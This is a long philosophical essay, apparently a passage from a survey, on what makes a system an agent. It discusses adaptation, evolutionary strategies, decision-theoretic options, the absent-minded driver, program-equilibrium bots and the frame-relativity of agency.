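| Withdrawal reflex | one stimulus to one person's foot | mostly not, though conditioning can change some reflexes |
| Withdrawal reflex | one generation | probably |
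| Thermostat | one temperature reading | no |
| Thermostat | one new model from the manufacturer | yes |
| Trained policy | one episode of use after training | no |
| Trained policy | one episode during training | yes |

Everitt is right that the division follows naturally once we have a repeated game. But the spinal reflex belongs to at least two repeated games, one played by a person over a lifetime and one played by a lineage over many generations, and the derivation gives no reason to choose one over the other. It replaces the question of what the policy is with the question of what is being repeated, which is easier to answer precisely but doesn't have a unique answer.

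### How long adaptation may take

The definition doesn't specify how soon an agent would adapt. In the paper's models, the rule responds immediately to a change in the mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring the rule after learning has settled, which would strictly require infinitely many games. A mouse that needs three episodes to notice that the cheese has moved therefore has the same model as one that needs three thousand. The model leaves out learning, including the period when the mouse is still getting it wrong.

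At the other extreme, some systems adapt too quickly for the model. Someone who slips once on an icy path may walk differently for the rest of the way. The slip is an object-level event, and in the model such events happen after the agent has settled on a policy. To include the walker's change of policy, we would need to add an arrow from the slip to the policy within the same episode, which would make the division between object-level and mechanism variables less clear.

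One way to avoid this is to say that the walker's policy never changed, because it always included the instruction "if you slip, take shorter steps". But then nothing would ever count as adapting its policy, because a history-dependent policy specifies a response to every possible history. A person who learns constantly for eighty years could be following one fixed policy. The other option is to divide the walk into shorter episodes, with a new policy for each step. Whether the walker adapts her policy then depends on how the modeller divides up the time, just as it did for the reflex.

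Frozen policies raise the same problem. Suppose the robot mouse can see the cheese and has learned to go towards it. When the cheese moves, the robot changes direction, but its rule stays the same, so by the definition it hasn't adapted. If it could also remember its recent slips, its frozen policy might include a response to a change in the ice, which would look just like learning to an outside observer.

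The idea of a proper agent depends on the same distinction. Learning changes the connections in a person's brain, and training changes the weights in a neural network, but Everitt counts only the person as adapting without being remade. The difference seems to be that the person contains the machinery for learning, while the training algorithm is usually separate from the policy. If so, a robot that contained both the policy and the algorithm would be a proper agent, and would stop being one if the algorithm were switched off. This distinction is reasonable, but it is about where we draw the boundary of the system. It doesn't depend on where the ability to adapt came from, since evolution gave people theirs.

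### Later answers

*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including Everitt, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. It uses four categories from Dennett: Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning, and Gregorian agents by learning from others. For example, a species may adapt to cold by growing warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat.

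They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts by making changes that last for different lengths of time, such as a human lifetime or an evolutionary timescale. We then no longer have to choose a single deadline for adaptation. The withdrawal reflex, for example, adapts over evolutionary time but hardly at all within a lifetime. They also propose measuring how well a system performs after a change, how many kinds of change it can handle, and how readily it can take on a new goal.

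The post puts language models in the Gregorian category, partly because users can teach them things in a prompt. This seems to conflict with the 2022 view that a frozen policy is generally not an agent, because a prompt doesn't change the trained network. The two views are compatible if the "policy" that adapts is the model's way of responding within one conversation. But that defines the episode differently, and the post doesn't give a rule for choosing the episode.

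In the earlier framework, either every agent could see an intervention before choosing a policy or none could. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) relaxes this assumption by allowing each agent to respond to a different set of interventions. A modeller could then represent a landlord who knows that someone has altered the heater and a tenant who doesn't. The modeller can therefore specify more exactly which changes a system adapts to, but still has to supply the mechanism variables.

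The theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) is also relevant to Carey's question about representation. A system that adapts well to all the changes the theorem covers must have the relevant causal information somewhere in its dispositions. But an ant with one inherited way of fighting doesn't have a different policy for each change. Its lineage would adapt by producing different ants in different conditions, so the theorem doesn't show that an individual ant represents anything.

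MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem of dividing the variables by leaving out mechanism variables. They point out that the 2022 method requires someone to label mechanism variables by hand and gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas their own score measures degrees of goal-directedness. A drawback is that the score depends on which situations a system actually gets into, so two policies that differ only in their first move can receive very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment.

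## Who chooses the policy, and who counts as a player

The tests so far start with a system and look for signs that it is an agent. Game theorists usually start by listing the agents, which they call players, and giving each one payoffs, then work out what the players will do. Their models can also include chance moves, assigned to "Nature", which is not counted as a player. Biologists have adapted these models to strategies that nobody chose.

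### Nature has a policy but no payoffs

Most games involve some chance, such as a dealer shuffling the cards or a door blowing open. Game theorists represent such events as moves by an extra participant called Nature, or "chance". *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines a model in which a single decision-maker moves after some histories and chance moves after others. Each chance move has a fixed probability, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Nature therefore has a stochastic, history-dependent policy.

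Nature is still not a player, because the model gives it no payoffs. If we tried to make it one by giving it a payoff of 0 for every outcome, all its policies would be equally good, and anyone who reasoned about Nature as an opponent could no longer count on the door being shut with probability 0.8. Leaving out the payoffs and stipulating the probability avoids this.

Piccione and Rubinstein describe the probabilities as the decision-maker's *belief* about what chance will do. On that reading, Nature's policy may describe the decision-maker more than it describes the doors.

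### Strategies that nobody chooses

Evolutionary game theory still assigns payoffs to strategies, but no one chooses the strategies. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who did much to develop the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, used "strategy" to mean an inherited disposition that determines what an animal will do in any situation. The payoffs are effects on the animal's expected number of offspring. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common because offspring inherit them.

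His best-known example is a contest between two animals over a resource. A "hawk" fights until it wins or is injured. A "dove" makes threats but retreats if the other attacks. Suppose winning the resource adds 4 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 10. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is (4 − 10)/2 = −3. When two doves meet, each has an expected payoff of 2, half the value of the resource.

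| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

If a fraction p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 4 − 7p on average and a dove earns 2 − 2p. These averages are equal at p = 0.4. Hawks earn more than doves when p is below 0.4 and less when it is above, and the type that earns more spreads.

The result is the same number if each animal can play hawk some of the time. Strategy I is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every alternative J, either E(I, I) > E(J, I), or the two are equal and E(I, J) > E(J, J), where E(X, Y) is what strategy X earns against strategy Y. Against an animal that plays hawk with probability 0.4, every strategy earns 1.2, so stability depends on the second condition. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability q, the original strategy earns 5(0.4 − q)² more than another such mutant would. This is positive for every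 q other than 0.4, so no mutant can spread.

Every animal would do better in a population of doves, where the average payoff is 2 instead of 1.2. If the animals could choose one strategy for all of them, they would choose dove. They end up at a hawk frequency of 0.4 because a single hawk among doves earns 4.

The withdrawal reflex is a strategy in Maynard Smith's sense because it is inherited and affects how many offspring an animal leaves. A rock's policy of staying put is not, because staying put doesn't lead to more rocks. Nature's moves, such as the wind blowing a door open, are not strategies either, because their consequences don't make them happen more often.

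Biologists often go further and describe an organism as trying to maximise its offspring. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha says he thinks this can be justified if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits work together towards one overall goal. Some genes break this unity. In mice and flies, for example, certain genes get into more than half of a male's working sperm by disabling the sperm that lack them, which can make him less fertile. If much of an organism worked like this, there would be no single goal to attribute to it. By this standard, the reflex contributes to an agent, the whole animal, but has too few parts to be an agent itself.

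Okasha distinguishes this from treating natural selection as the agent, a "Mother Nature" who chooses among variants, and he is more sceptical of the latter. The hawk-dove example suggests why, since a chooser who wanted the animals to have as many offspring as possible would not have left them at 1.2. Everitt's remark that a reflex reflects a decision by evolution also treats natural selection as the agent.

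Don Ross argues in *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005) that insects fit the economist's notion of an agent better than people do. An economic agent has one consistent set of preferences, and its behaviour changes when the costs and benefits of its options change. An insect comes close because it inherits most of its preferences and keeps them for its short life. A person's preferences change with age and company, and they can conflict with each other, as when someone sets an early alarm and then switches it off. Ross considers a whole human life more like a community of economic agents than a single agent.

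An economic agent needs more than stable preferences, since even a rock could be said to have those. Its behavior must also respond to changes in costs and benefits, and a rock's does not. A thermostat has a similar problem, since it switches on below 20 degrees whatever the price of fuel. A bee does respond, because it leaves a patch of flowers sooner when there is a better patch nearby. This doesn't show that bees deliberate, but the economist's notion of an agent doesn't require deliberation.

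### What a decision-maker can choose

According to decision theory, someone who does choose should pick the option with the highest expected utility. Applying this rule requires an account of what her options are.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks it is almost right to say that an agent's options are the acts she can perform. Roughly, she can do something, in the sense that matters here, if some variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to a decision that brings it about. Which way a hiker turns at a junction depends on her beliefs and desires, but someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she thinks or wants. Likewise, someone who steps on an unseen pin will lift her foot whatever she believes or wants, so keeping it down is not one of her options.

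The hard part is describing the acts. In Schwarz's example, you find a shrub with berries that might be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. Say you are 70% sure they are blueberries, and that eating a blueberry is worth 5, eating a tutsan berry −50 and walking away 0. The expected utility of "eat a berry" is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 50 = −11.5, so you should walk away. But if the berries are in fact blueberries, "eat a blueberry" truly describes an act you can perform, and its expected utility is 5. If it counted as an option, the theory would imply that you should eat.

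So the description of an act must leave out anything you are unsure of, but it must also be detailed enough to distinguish the act from every other act available. These two requirements conflict. Schwarz uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind. The marksman controls his joints so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of positions, but he could not describe any of them precisely, let alone be certain which one he had taken.

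One response is that we choose only our decisions or intentions, which seem more secure than bodily movements. This does not help the marksman, who doesn't know exactly which angle he decided on either. Jeffrey proposed instead that an option is a set of probabilities for different acts. For example, a robot that signals its motors to move left might be choosing "move left with probability 0.8, stay put with probability 0.2". But those probabilities depend on what the robot believes about its surroundings. Suppose it always moves on a dry floor, moves half the time on a slippery one, and never moves if there is a wall in the way. If it gives the dry floor, the slippery floor and the wall probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its chance of moving is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. If it learns that the floor is slippery but still gives the wall a probability of 0.1, the chance falls to 0.45. Jeffrey's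 account does not explain how the robot works out these chances.

Schwarz's solution is to give each internal control state, such as a particular motor command, its own label in the agent's probabilities. The label X* has no meaning apart from its connection to the command X, which goes out when deliberation selects X*. The agent learns from experience how likely various movements are given X*, and can revise these probabilities when the floor changes. The marksman has thousands of labels and doesn't need a description for any of them.

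An ordinary thermostat has two control states, one for each position of its switch, but it has no options in Schwarz's sense because it has no probabilities or utilities for the labels to be connected to. Problems can arise even for agents that have both. Schwarz imagines a demon who monitors your brain and strikes you down if you are about to decide to turn left, so you cannot decide to turn left even though you might have every reason to. He excludes such cases by restricting decision theory to situations in which the agent has full control over her decisions.

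### Acting on the builder's policy

Schwarz's options cover a single moment of choice. Supporters of *updateless decision theory* say that an agent should instead act on the policy that looked best before it received any information. One argument for this view starts with the agent's builder.

Suppose an engineer builds a robot to earn money for her. Its earnings depend on what it does, and may also depend on what it *would* do in other circumstances, because other people might predict that. Assume that nothing else about its wiring matters. The engineer could then work out the best policy and hard-wire it, or she could equally well install the calculation she would have used to find that policy and let the robot act on the result. With the calculation installed, the robot would choose its actions by working out which policy its builder would have wanted.

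A standard example shows how this differs from choosing the best act. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the robot for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the robot $10,000, but only if he predicts that the robot would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100, but an updateless robot still pays.

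Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study what happens to learners in a similar problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. A learner can take one box or two. A predictor has already filled the boxes, and he can predict the learner's policy but not how it will come out on a particular occasion. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the rewards are:

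| | Prediction "one box" (probability p) | Prediction "two boxes" (probability 1 − p) | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Take two boxes | 15 | 5 | 10p + 5 |

Whatever p is, taking two boxes yields 5 more than taking one. But the expected reward of the whole policy is p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which is highest when the learner always takes one box. Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that the learner follows that policy. They prove that standard learners, which estimate a value for each action and come to prefer the best, can settle only on strongly ratifiable policies if they keep exploring enough. The only such policy here is to always take two boxes, which earns 5, while always taking one box would earn 10.

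The builder's argument is convincing about what to build, but it is less clear that it applies to what an existing agent should do. A causal decision theorist, who evaluates an act by what it causes, can agree that the engineer should build a robot that takes one box and still think that a chooser in front of two full boxes should take both. The analogy also fits people badly. If anything built them, it was natural selection, and few people would accept that they should follow whichever policy would have left the most descendants.

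The engineer also needs a reason to install a chooser. If she already knows the best policy and it is short, as it is for a thermostat, hard-wiring it is simpler and works just as well. A chooser is useful when there are too many situations to work through in advance. A chess program, for example, needs to find a move only for the current position. The way a policy is implemented can also sometimes affect the result, since a thermostat that did elaborate calculations could warm its own sensor.

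### The absent-minded driver

Choosing an act and choosing a policy can lead to different decisions even without a predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein's example is a driver planning his way home from a bar. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (4). If he misses both, he has to stay in a motel (1). The intersections look the same and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he has to follow the same rule at both.

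If he drives on at each intersection with probability p, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p). The plan is worth

V(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

Always exiting is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1. The best plan is p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Now he arrives at an intersection. Over many trips with this plan he would reach the first intersection every time and the second two times in three, so a fraction 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of his arrivals are at the first. If he gives that a probability of 3/5 and reconsiders the whole plan, its value is

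3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (p + 4(1 − p)) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

The first bracket is the value of starting out, and the second is the value of being at the last exit. The total is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3. So he seems to have a reason to change his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences are the same. But changing it would leave him worse off, because a driver who uses p = 1/3 throughout averages only V(1/3) = 1.

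A driver who uses p = 1/3 should in turn think it more likely (3/4) that he is at the first intersection, which makes 1/2 the best plan, and so on. The revisions settle at p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. This is the only plan he would keep after this kind of reconsideration, and it is worse than the one he made in the bar.

Part of the oddity arises even when there is no decision to make. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) replaces the driver with a passenger in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. Before setting off, she assigns probability 1/2 to the car taking the first exit. When she finds herself at an intersection and can't remember whether it is the first, the same way of counting arrivals gives a probability of 2/3 that it is, so the probability that the car takes the first exit is only 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Her probability has changed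 even though she has received no new information.

The driver does have a decision, and Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that he has misunderstood it. At an intersection he controls only what he does there. The calculation that led to 1/3 assumed that by changing his plan now, he also changes what he does at the other intersection. If he instead takes it as given that he drives on there with probability 2/3, then:

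- exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6;
- driving on is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Any other value of p would give him a reason to depart. For example, if he expected always to drive on at the other intersection, he would prefer to exit.

| What the driver takes himself to control | Probability of driving on | Average payoff |
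| --- | --- | --- |
| the whole plan, from the bar | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| the plan from this intersection onwards | 4/9 | about 1.19 |
| this turn only | 2/3 | 4/3 |

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein respond to their critics by asking why the driver should believe that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also criticise an answer by the economist Itzhak Gilboa. His *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) argues that no information set should contain two decisions on the same path, and models the driver as two agents who each take the other's behaviour as given. But two agents could follow different policies, which the driver can't do. If one always exits and the other always drives on, and each is equally likely to come first, their average payoff is 2.

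Their objection about evidence is a good one, but it doesn't justify the plan of 1/3. Even if changing his mind now shows that he will do the same at the next intersection, it can't change what he did at one he has already passed. The calculation holds the 3/5 fixed while treating p as free, although the 3/5 depends on what he does at the first intersection. The reply of Aumann and colleagues also has a weakness, because it relies on counting arrivals. Piccione and Rubinstein describe another reasonable way to assign the probabilities, by splitting the chance of each complete trip equally among the intersections on it. The driver would then give the first intersection a probability of 2/3, and driving on would have a higher expected payoff than exiting (5/3 against 4/3).

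Someone who controls only the present act can also get stuck with a bad plan. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which someone makes a choice, forgets it, and then chooses again. One pair of choices is best, but a worse pair also passes the test, because changing either choice alone doesn't help.

The conflict arises only if the driver reconsiders on the road. If he set a mechanical randomiser to 2/3 in the bar and let it steer, his average payoff would be 4/3 and there would be no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore distinguish between points where someone decides and points where a strategy is merely executed. A thermostat reading and a pin under the foot are points of execution.

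### Opponents that are fixed rules

A player may also face an opponent that makes no decisions, and must choose how to treat it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study this case in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, where computer programs play a one-round prisoner's dilemma with access to each other's source code. Mutual cooperation gives each program 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. Let a lone defector get 3 and the cooperator 0.

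Two of the programs are as simple as the rock. CooperateBot cooperates and DefectBot defects, whatever code they receive. A third program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other copy defect.

The more flexible FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) writes FairBot as a policy whose input is the other player's policy. This would be circular if policies were unrestricted functions. If you had n policies and I could respond to each in two ways, I would have 2^n policies, and you would then need 2^(2^n) to respond to all of mine. Source code avoids this problem because it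 is finite text, and any program can take any text as input.

Barasz and colleagues show that FairBot cooperates when it plays itself, although mutual defection also seems possible. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If there is a proof of P, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so "if P is provable, then P" is true by construction, and arithmetic can prove it. By Löb's theorem, whenever arithmetic proves a statement of that form, it also proves P. FairBot therefore finds a proof of P and cooperates.

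FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, and gets 2 when it could have had 3. PrudentBot corrects this with a second condition. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it *and* that the opponent defects against DefectBot. (The second proof may use the extra assumption that arithmetic is consistent, which it needs to show that a program like FairBot will never find a proof that DefectBot cooperates.) The payoffs to the program in each row are:

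| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot, which may seem unkind, by pointing out that we exploit unconditional cooperators all the time. If you have a cold, for example, you must decide whether to go out and infect people. The virus could in principle mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma with a CooperateBot, and nobody thinks you should spread the virus for its own sake. They add that if the virus could predict your behaviour and mutate accordingly, you might well negotiate with it.

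By their formal definition, CooperateBot is as much an agent as PrudentBot. Programs earn cooperation by acting on predictions about the other side, but PrudentBot's test doesn't quite detect this. A program that defects if its input is DefectBot's code and cooperates otherwise predicts nothing, and is no more sophisticated than the rule "bend the leg if and only if the stimulus is painful". But it meets both of PrudentBot's conditions, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 2 from an opponent that would have cooperated unconditionally with almost anyone.

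FairBot and PrudentBot are also fixed rules, so they don't choose to be fair or prudent. The choice happens in an earlier game, whose players are the people who select which programs to submit. Their selections form a *program equilibrium* if neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

### Which algorithm a process runs

*Functional decision theory* moves the choice from the programmer to the program. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains that the theory treats an agent as one instance of a decision algorithm, combined with beliefs and utilities. The agent should consider what would happen if the algorithm gave a different output everywhere it runs. In a prisoner's dilemma, twins who run the same algorithm will make the same choice, so the theory recommends cooperating.

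This advice assumes there is a fact about whether the twin runs the same algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill denies that there is. He imagines two calculators that work identically, except that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. Nothing inside either calculator determines whether they run the same algorithm, because that depends on what the minus sign means. They run different algorithms if it means the same on both, but the same one if the second calculator comes from a country where a minus sign marks positive numbers.

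Thermostats can differ in the same way. Suppose one sends a high voltage when the room is below 20 degrees and a low voltage otherwise, and another does the opposite. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on what we take a high voltage to mean. If we decide that by looking at the boilers they are connected to, the answer depends on more than the thermostats.

One reply is that some interpretations are better than others. Given a long enough dictionary, someone could interpret the heat moving through a rock as a chess program, but the dictionary would have to grow with every move and would itself have to supply the moves. Preferring short interpretations rules this out, but it doesn't help with the calculators, because "minus means negative" and "minus means positive" are equally short.

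Another reply accepts the indeterminacy. Decision theorists already let agents differ in the probabilities they start with, so perhaps each agent can also decide which algorithms count as the same. That makes the theory harder to apply, since two people with the same evidence and utilities could disagree about whether to cooperate with a twin and have no way to settle it.

The program games suggest a better answer. FairBot cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use different proof systems. It checks whether its opponent will cooperate, not whether the opponent runs the same algorithm, and the rules of the game specify which output counts as cooperating. Similarly, the useful fact about the calculators is that anyone who knows what one displays can work out what the other does, whatever the signs mean. But this fact only describes how two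 outputs are related, and functional decision theory must also specify which outputs would change along with the agent's own.

Functional decision theory also needs an account of what would follow if something mathematically impossible were true, a requirement Kocurek examines in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. If an algorithm returns "cooperate" for a certain input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, so asking what would happen if it returned "defect" is like asking what would happen if 7 + 5 were 13. Kocurek notes that the theory's proponents admit they don't have a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

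## Whether the classifications have determinate answers

Even if two calculators work identically inside, there can be no settled answer to whether they run the same algorithm. Similarly, perhaps nothing about a thermostat settles whether it is an agent. Ryan Carey had a similar doubt about reflexes and ants. But "there is no determinate answer" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

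### Four kinds of indeterminacy

| Claim about "agent" | Familiar parallel | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is vague | "tall" | people who know all the facts still hesitate over cases in the middle |
| It is ambiguous | "bank" | the dispute disappears once each side says what it means |
| It is relative to a frame | "moving" | the verdict changes with the choice of description, although the system and the concept stay the same |
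| There is no fact of the matter | the number of hairs on Hamlet's head | rival answers fit everything the system does and would do, and nothing else favours either |

There is good evidence that the boundary between agents and non-agents is vague. The makers of a thermostat that responds only to the latest reading could upgrade it each year to store one more reading and use the stored readings to adjust its rule. After enough upgrades, it may learn how the house behaves in every season, but no single upgrade seems to turn it into an agent.

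Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, treat agency as a spectrum. They grade systems by how they generate actions, how well they represent the outcomes of those actions, and how they adapt when those outcomes change. They exclude the ordinary thermostat because it has no way to adapt. The thermostat that gives up after ten readings without a rise is harder to place, because its past affects what it does, but only in the one way its designer foresaw. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) also grades systems along several dimensions. Its borderline cases include recommendation systems, and models that may cross the threshold when someone connects them to external systems.

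Other disagreements arise because the word "agent" is ambiguous. The withdrawal reflex clearly is an agent if agents only need sensors and actuators, and clearly isn't one if they have to compare the predicted consequences of their actions. Once two people who disagree about the reflex have said which concept they are using, they may only disagree about which concept should be called "agent."

The claim that there is no fact of the matter is the hardest to support, because it has to hold even after someone has chosen a concept, drawn a line through the vague cases and specified a frame. The best candidate is the choice between rival sets of beliefs and goals that fit a thermostat's whole policy equally well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines tests that infer goals from behaviour and tests that look for goals in a model's internal states, and concludes that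 nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is weaker than the claim that there is no fact, because some facts can't be measured, such as the number of dinosaurs alive on a particular day.

### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that agency is relative. They start from a 2009 account of agency by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) summarises as having three conditions: individuality, an asymmetry in how the system and its surroundings interact, and norms. Abel and colleagues split the last condition into having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it. They argue that each of the resulting four conditions depends on a commitment that the observer has to supply, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

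| Condition for agency | What the frame supplies |
| --- | --- |
| The system has a boundary | where the boundary runs |
| It is the source of its own actions | a reference object, such as a set of causal variables |
| It has a goal | a standard for when goal pursuit is meaningful |
| It adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of the goal | which changes of behaviour count as adaptation |

Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary between an agent and its surroundings with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. It makes sense to count the stick as part of her when she is feeling her way across a dark room, because she observes the floor with it, but it makes more sense to count it as part of her surroundings when she is examining it.

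*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that a state's value may depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Engineers can often treat a processing step as part of either the learner or its environment. Suppose, for example, that a thermostat tosses a coin at exactly 20 degrees to decide whether to switch on, and that switching on is worth 8 and staying off is worth 4. If the coin is inside the boundary, the thermostat has a random policy and being at 20 degrees is worth 6. If the coin is outside, the thermostat observes the coin and follows a fixed rule, so there are two states, "20 and heads" and "20 and tails", worth 8 and 4.

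To assess the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' procedure for discovering agents, which starts from a list of variables. Abel and colleagues claim that in some cases the procedure identifies an agent with one plausible list but not with another.

Since every policy maximises some utility function, everything with outputs has a goal in a trivial sense. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat whose goal is to set the room to 20 degrees whatever happens, and a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. An observer needs a principle for dismissing these goals as meaningless, such as Dennett's test of whether the goal helps explain the system.

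**Adaptivity.** The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the question is what it adapts to. A thermostat adapts to changes in temperature but not to a heater that starts to cool the room. Abel and colleagues proved a related result in 2023, that whether any policy is adaptive depends on which changes of behaviour the observer treats as meaningful. For example, if the basic behaviours are "heating on" and "heating off", the thermostat changes its behaviour whenever the room crosses 20 degrees, but if "on below 20, off otherwise" is itself a basic behaviour, it never changes.

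Even a rock can count as adaptive if the set of basic behaviours is strange enough. Let behaviour A be "stay put in the rain and move when it is dry", and let behaviour B be the reverse. A rock that never moves fits A whenever it rains and B whenever it is dry, so we could say it switches from B to A whenever it starts to rain.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is frame-dependent because it is a conjunction of frame-dependent conditions. This doesn't follow automatically. Suppose a system is the source of its actions only in frame 1 and has a meaningful goal only in frame 2. Both conditions depend on the frame, but the system fails one of them in each frame, so it isn't an agent in either.

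The argument works if we can combine the variables from frame 1 with the standard for goals from frame 2. We usually can, but not always, because the parts of a frame constrain each other. For example, if a model leaves out the room's temperature, we can't use it to attribute a goal about temperature to the thermostat.

The premises are also narrower than the conclusion. Abel and colleagues claim that *nearly all* agents have several plausible boundaries, that *there exist* cases in which the choice of variables matters, and that *many* systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. They conclude that *any* measurement of agency has to be relative to a frame. The premises are compatible with some systems being agents, or non-agents, in every plausible frame. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof, and they describe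 their argument as purely philosophical.

### The blueprint and the thermometer

Kenton and colleagues give the clearest worked example of relativity. A designer draws a blueprint (B), workers use it to build a thermometer (T), and the thermometer's reading is correct or incorrect (C). Each variable directly affects the next.

A designer will draw a different blueprint if she knows that everyone has started to measure temperature on a different scale, or that the workers have started to interpret blueprints by a new convention. With all three variables in the model, the discovery procedure therefore labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the reading its utility.

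Another modeller might leave out the blueprint. A change of scale then leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the decision. A third modeller might keep the blueprint but leave out correctness, which makes the blueprint a decision whose purpose is to produce a particular kind of thermometer.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | blueprint | correct reading |
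| Thermometer, correct reading | thermometer | correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues explain that the thermometer can be a decision in one model and not in another because its mechanism variable means something different in each. In the full model, the variable is the way workers turn blueprints into instruments, and they would follow the same conventions whatever the scale. In the model without the blueprint, it is how likely each kind of thermometer is, which does depend on the scale. The classifications are answers to different questions, so they can all be true.

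All three models in the example contain an agent, so the example shows that the labels "decision" and "goal" depend on the choice of variables, but not that the existence of an agent does. To show that, we need a case such as the thermostat, whose model contains an agent only if it includes the designers. Even then, leaving people out of a model doesn't mean denying that they exist.

The three-variable model also contains more information than the others. You can derive each of them from it by dropping a variable, but you can't recover the blueprint from a model that omits it. Kenton and colleagues write about variables that exist "in reality" and are missing from a model, which suggests that they consider some models more complete than others.

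### Relative or arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the commitments in a frame "arbitrary". This could mean that nothing about the system forces an observer to choose one frame over another, or that no frame is better than any other for any purpose. Their argument supports at most the first, weaker reading. They seem to accept this, since they ask which principles for choosing frames are defensible and suggest predictive or explanatory power as one candidate.

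Velocity is relative to a frame of reference, but claims about it can still be objectively right or wrong. If a passenger walks forwards at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Neither figure is more correct, but someone who says that it is 5 relative to the track is wrong. A formula converts velocities from one frame to another, and at ordinary speeds it is just subtraction. Some facts also hold in every frame, such as whether two trains collide.

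We can look for the same features in agency. One is that answers within a frame can be wrong. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a type of learning system made up of an actor and a critic. The critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The critic's utility is minus the square of its error. If the critic estimates 5 for going left and 3 for going right, the actor goes left. If the reward is then 2, the critic's utility is −(2 − 5)² = −9, and it has a reason to revise its estimate.

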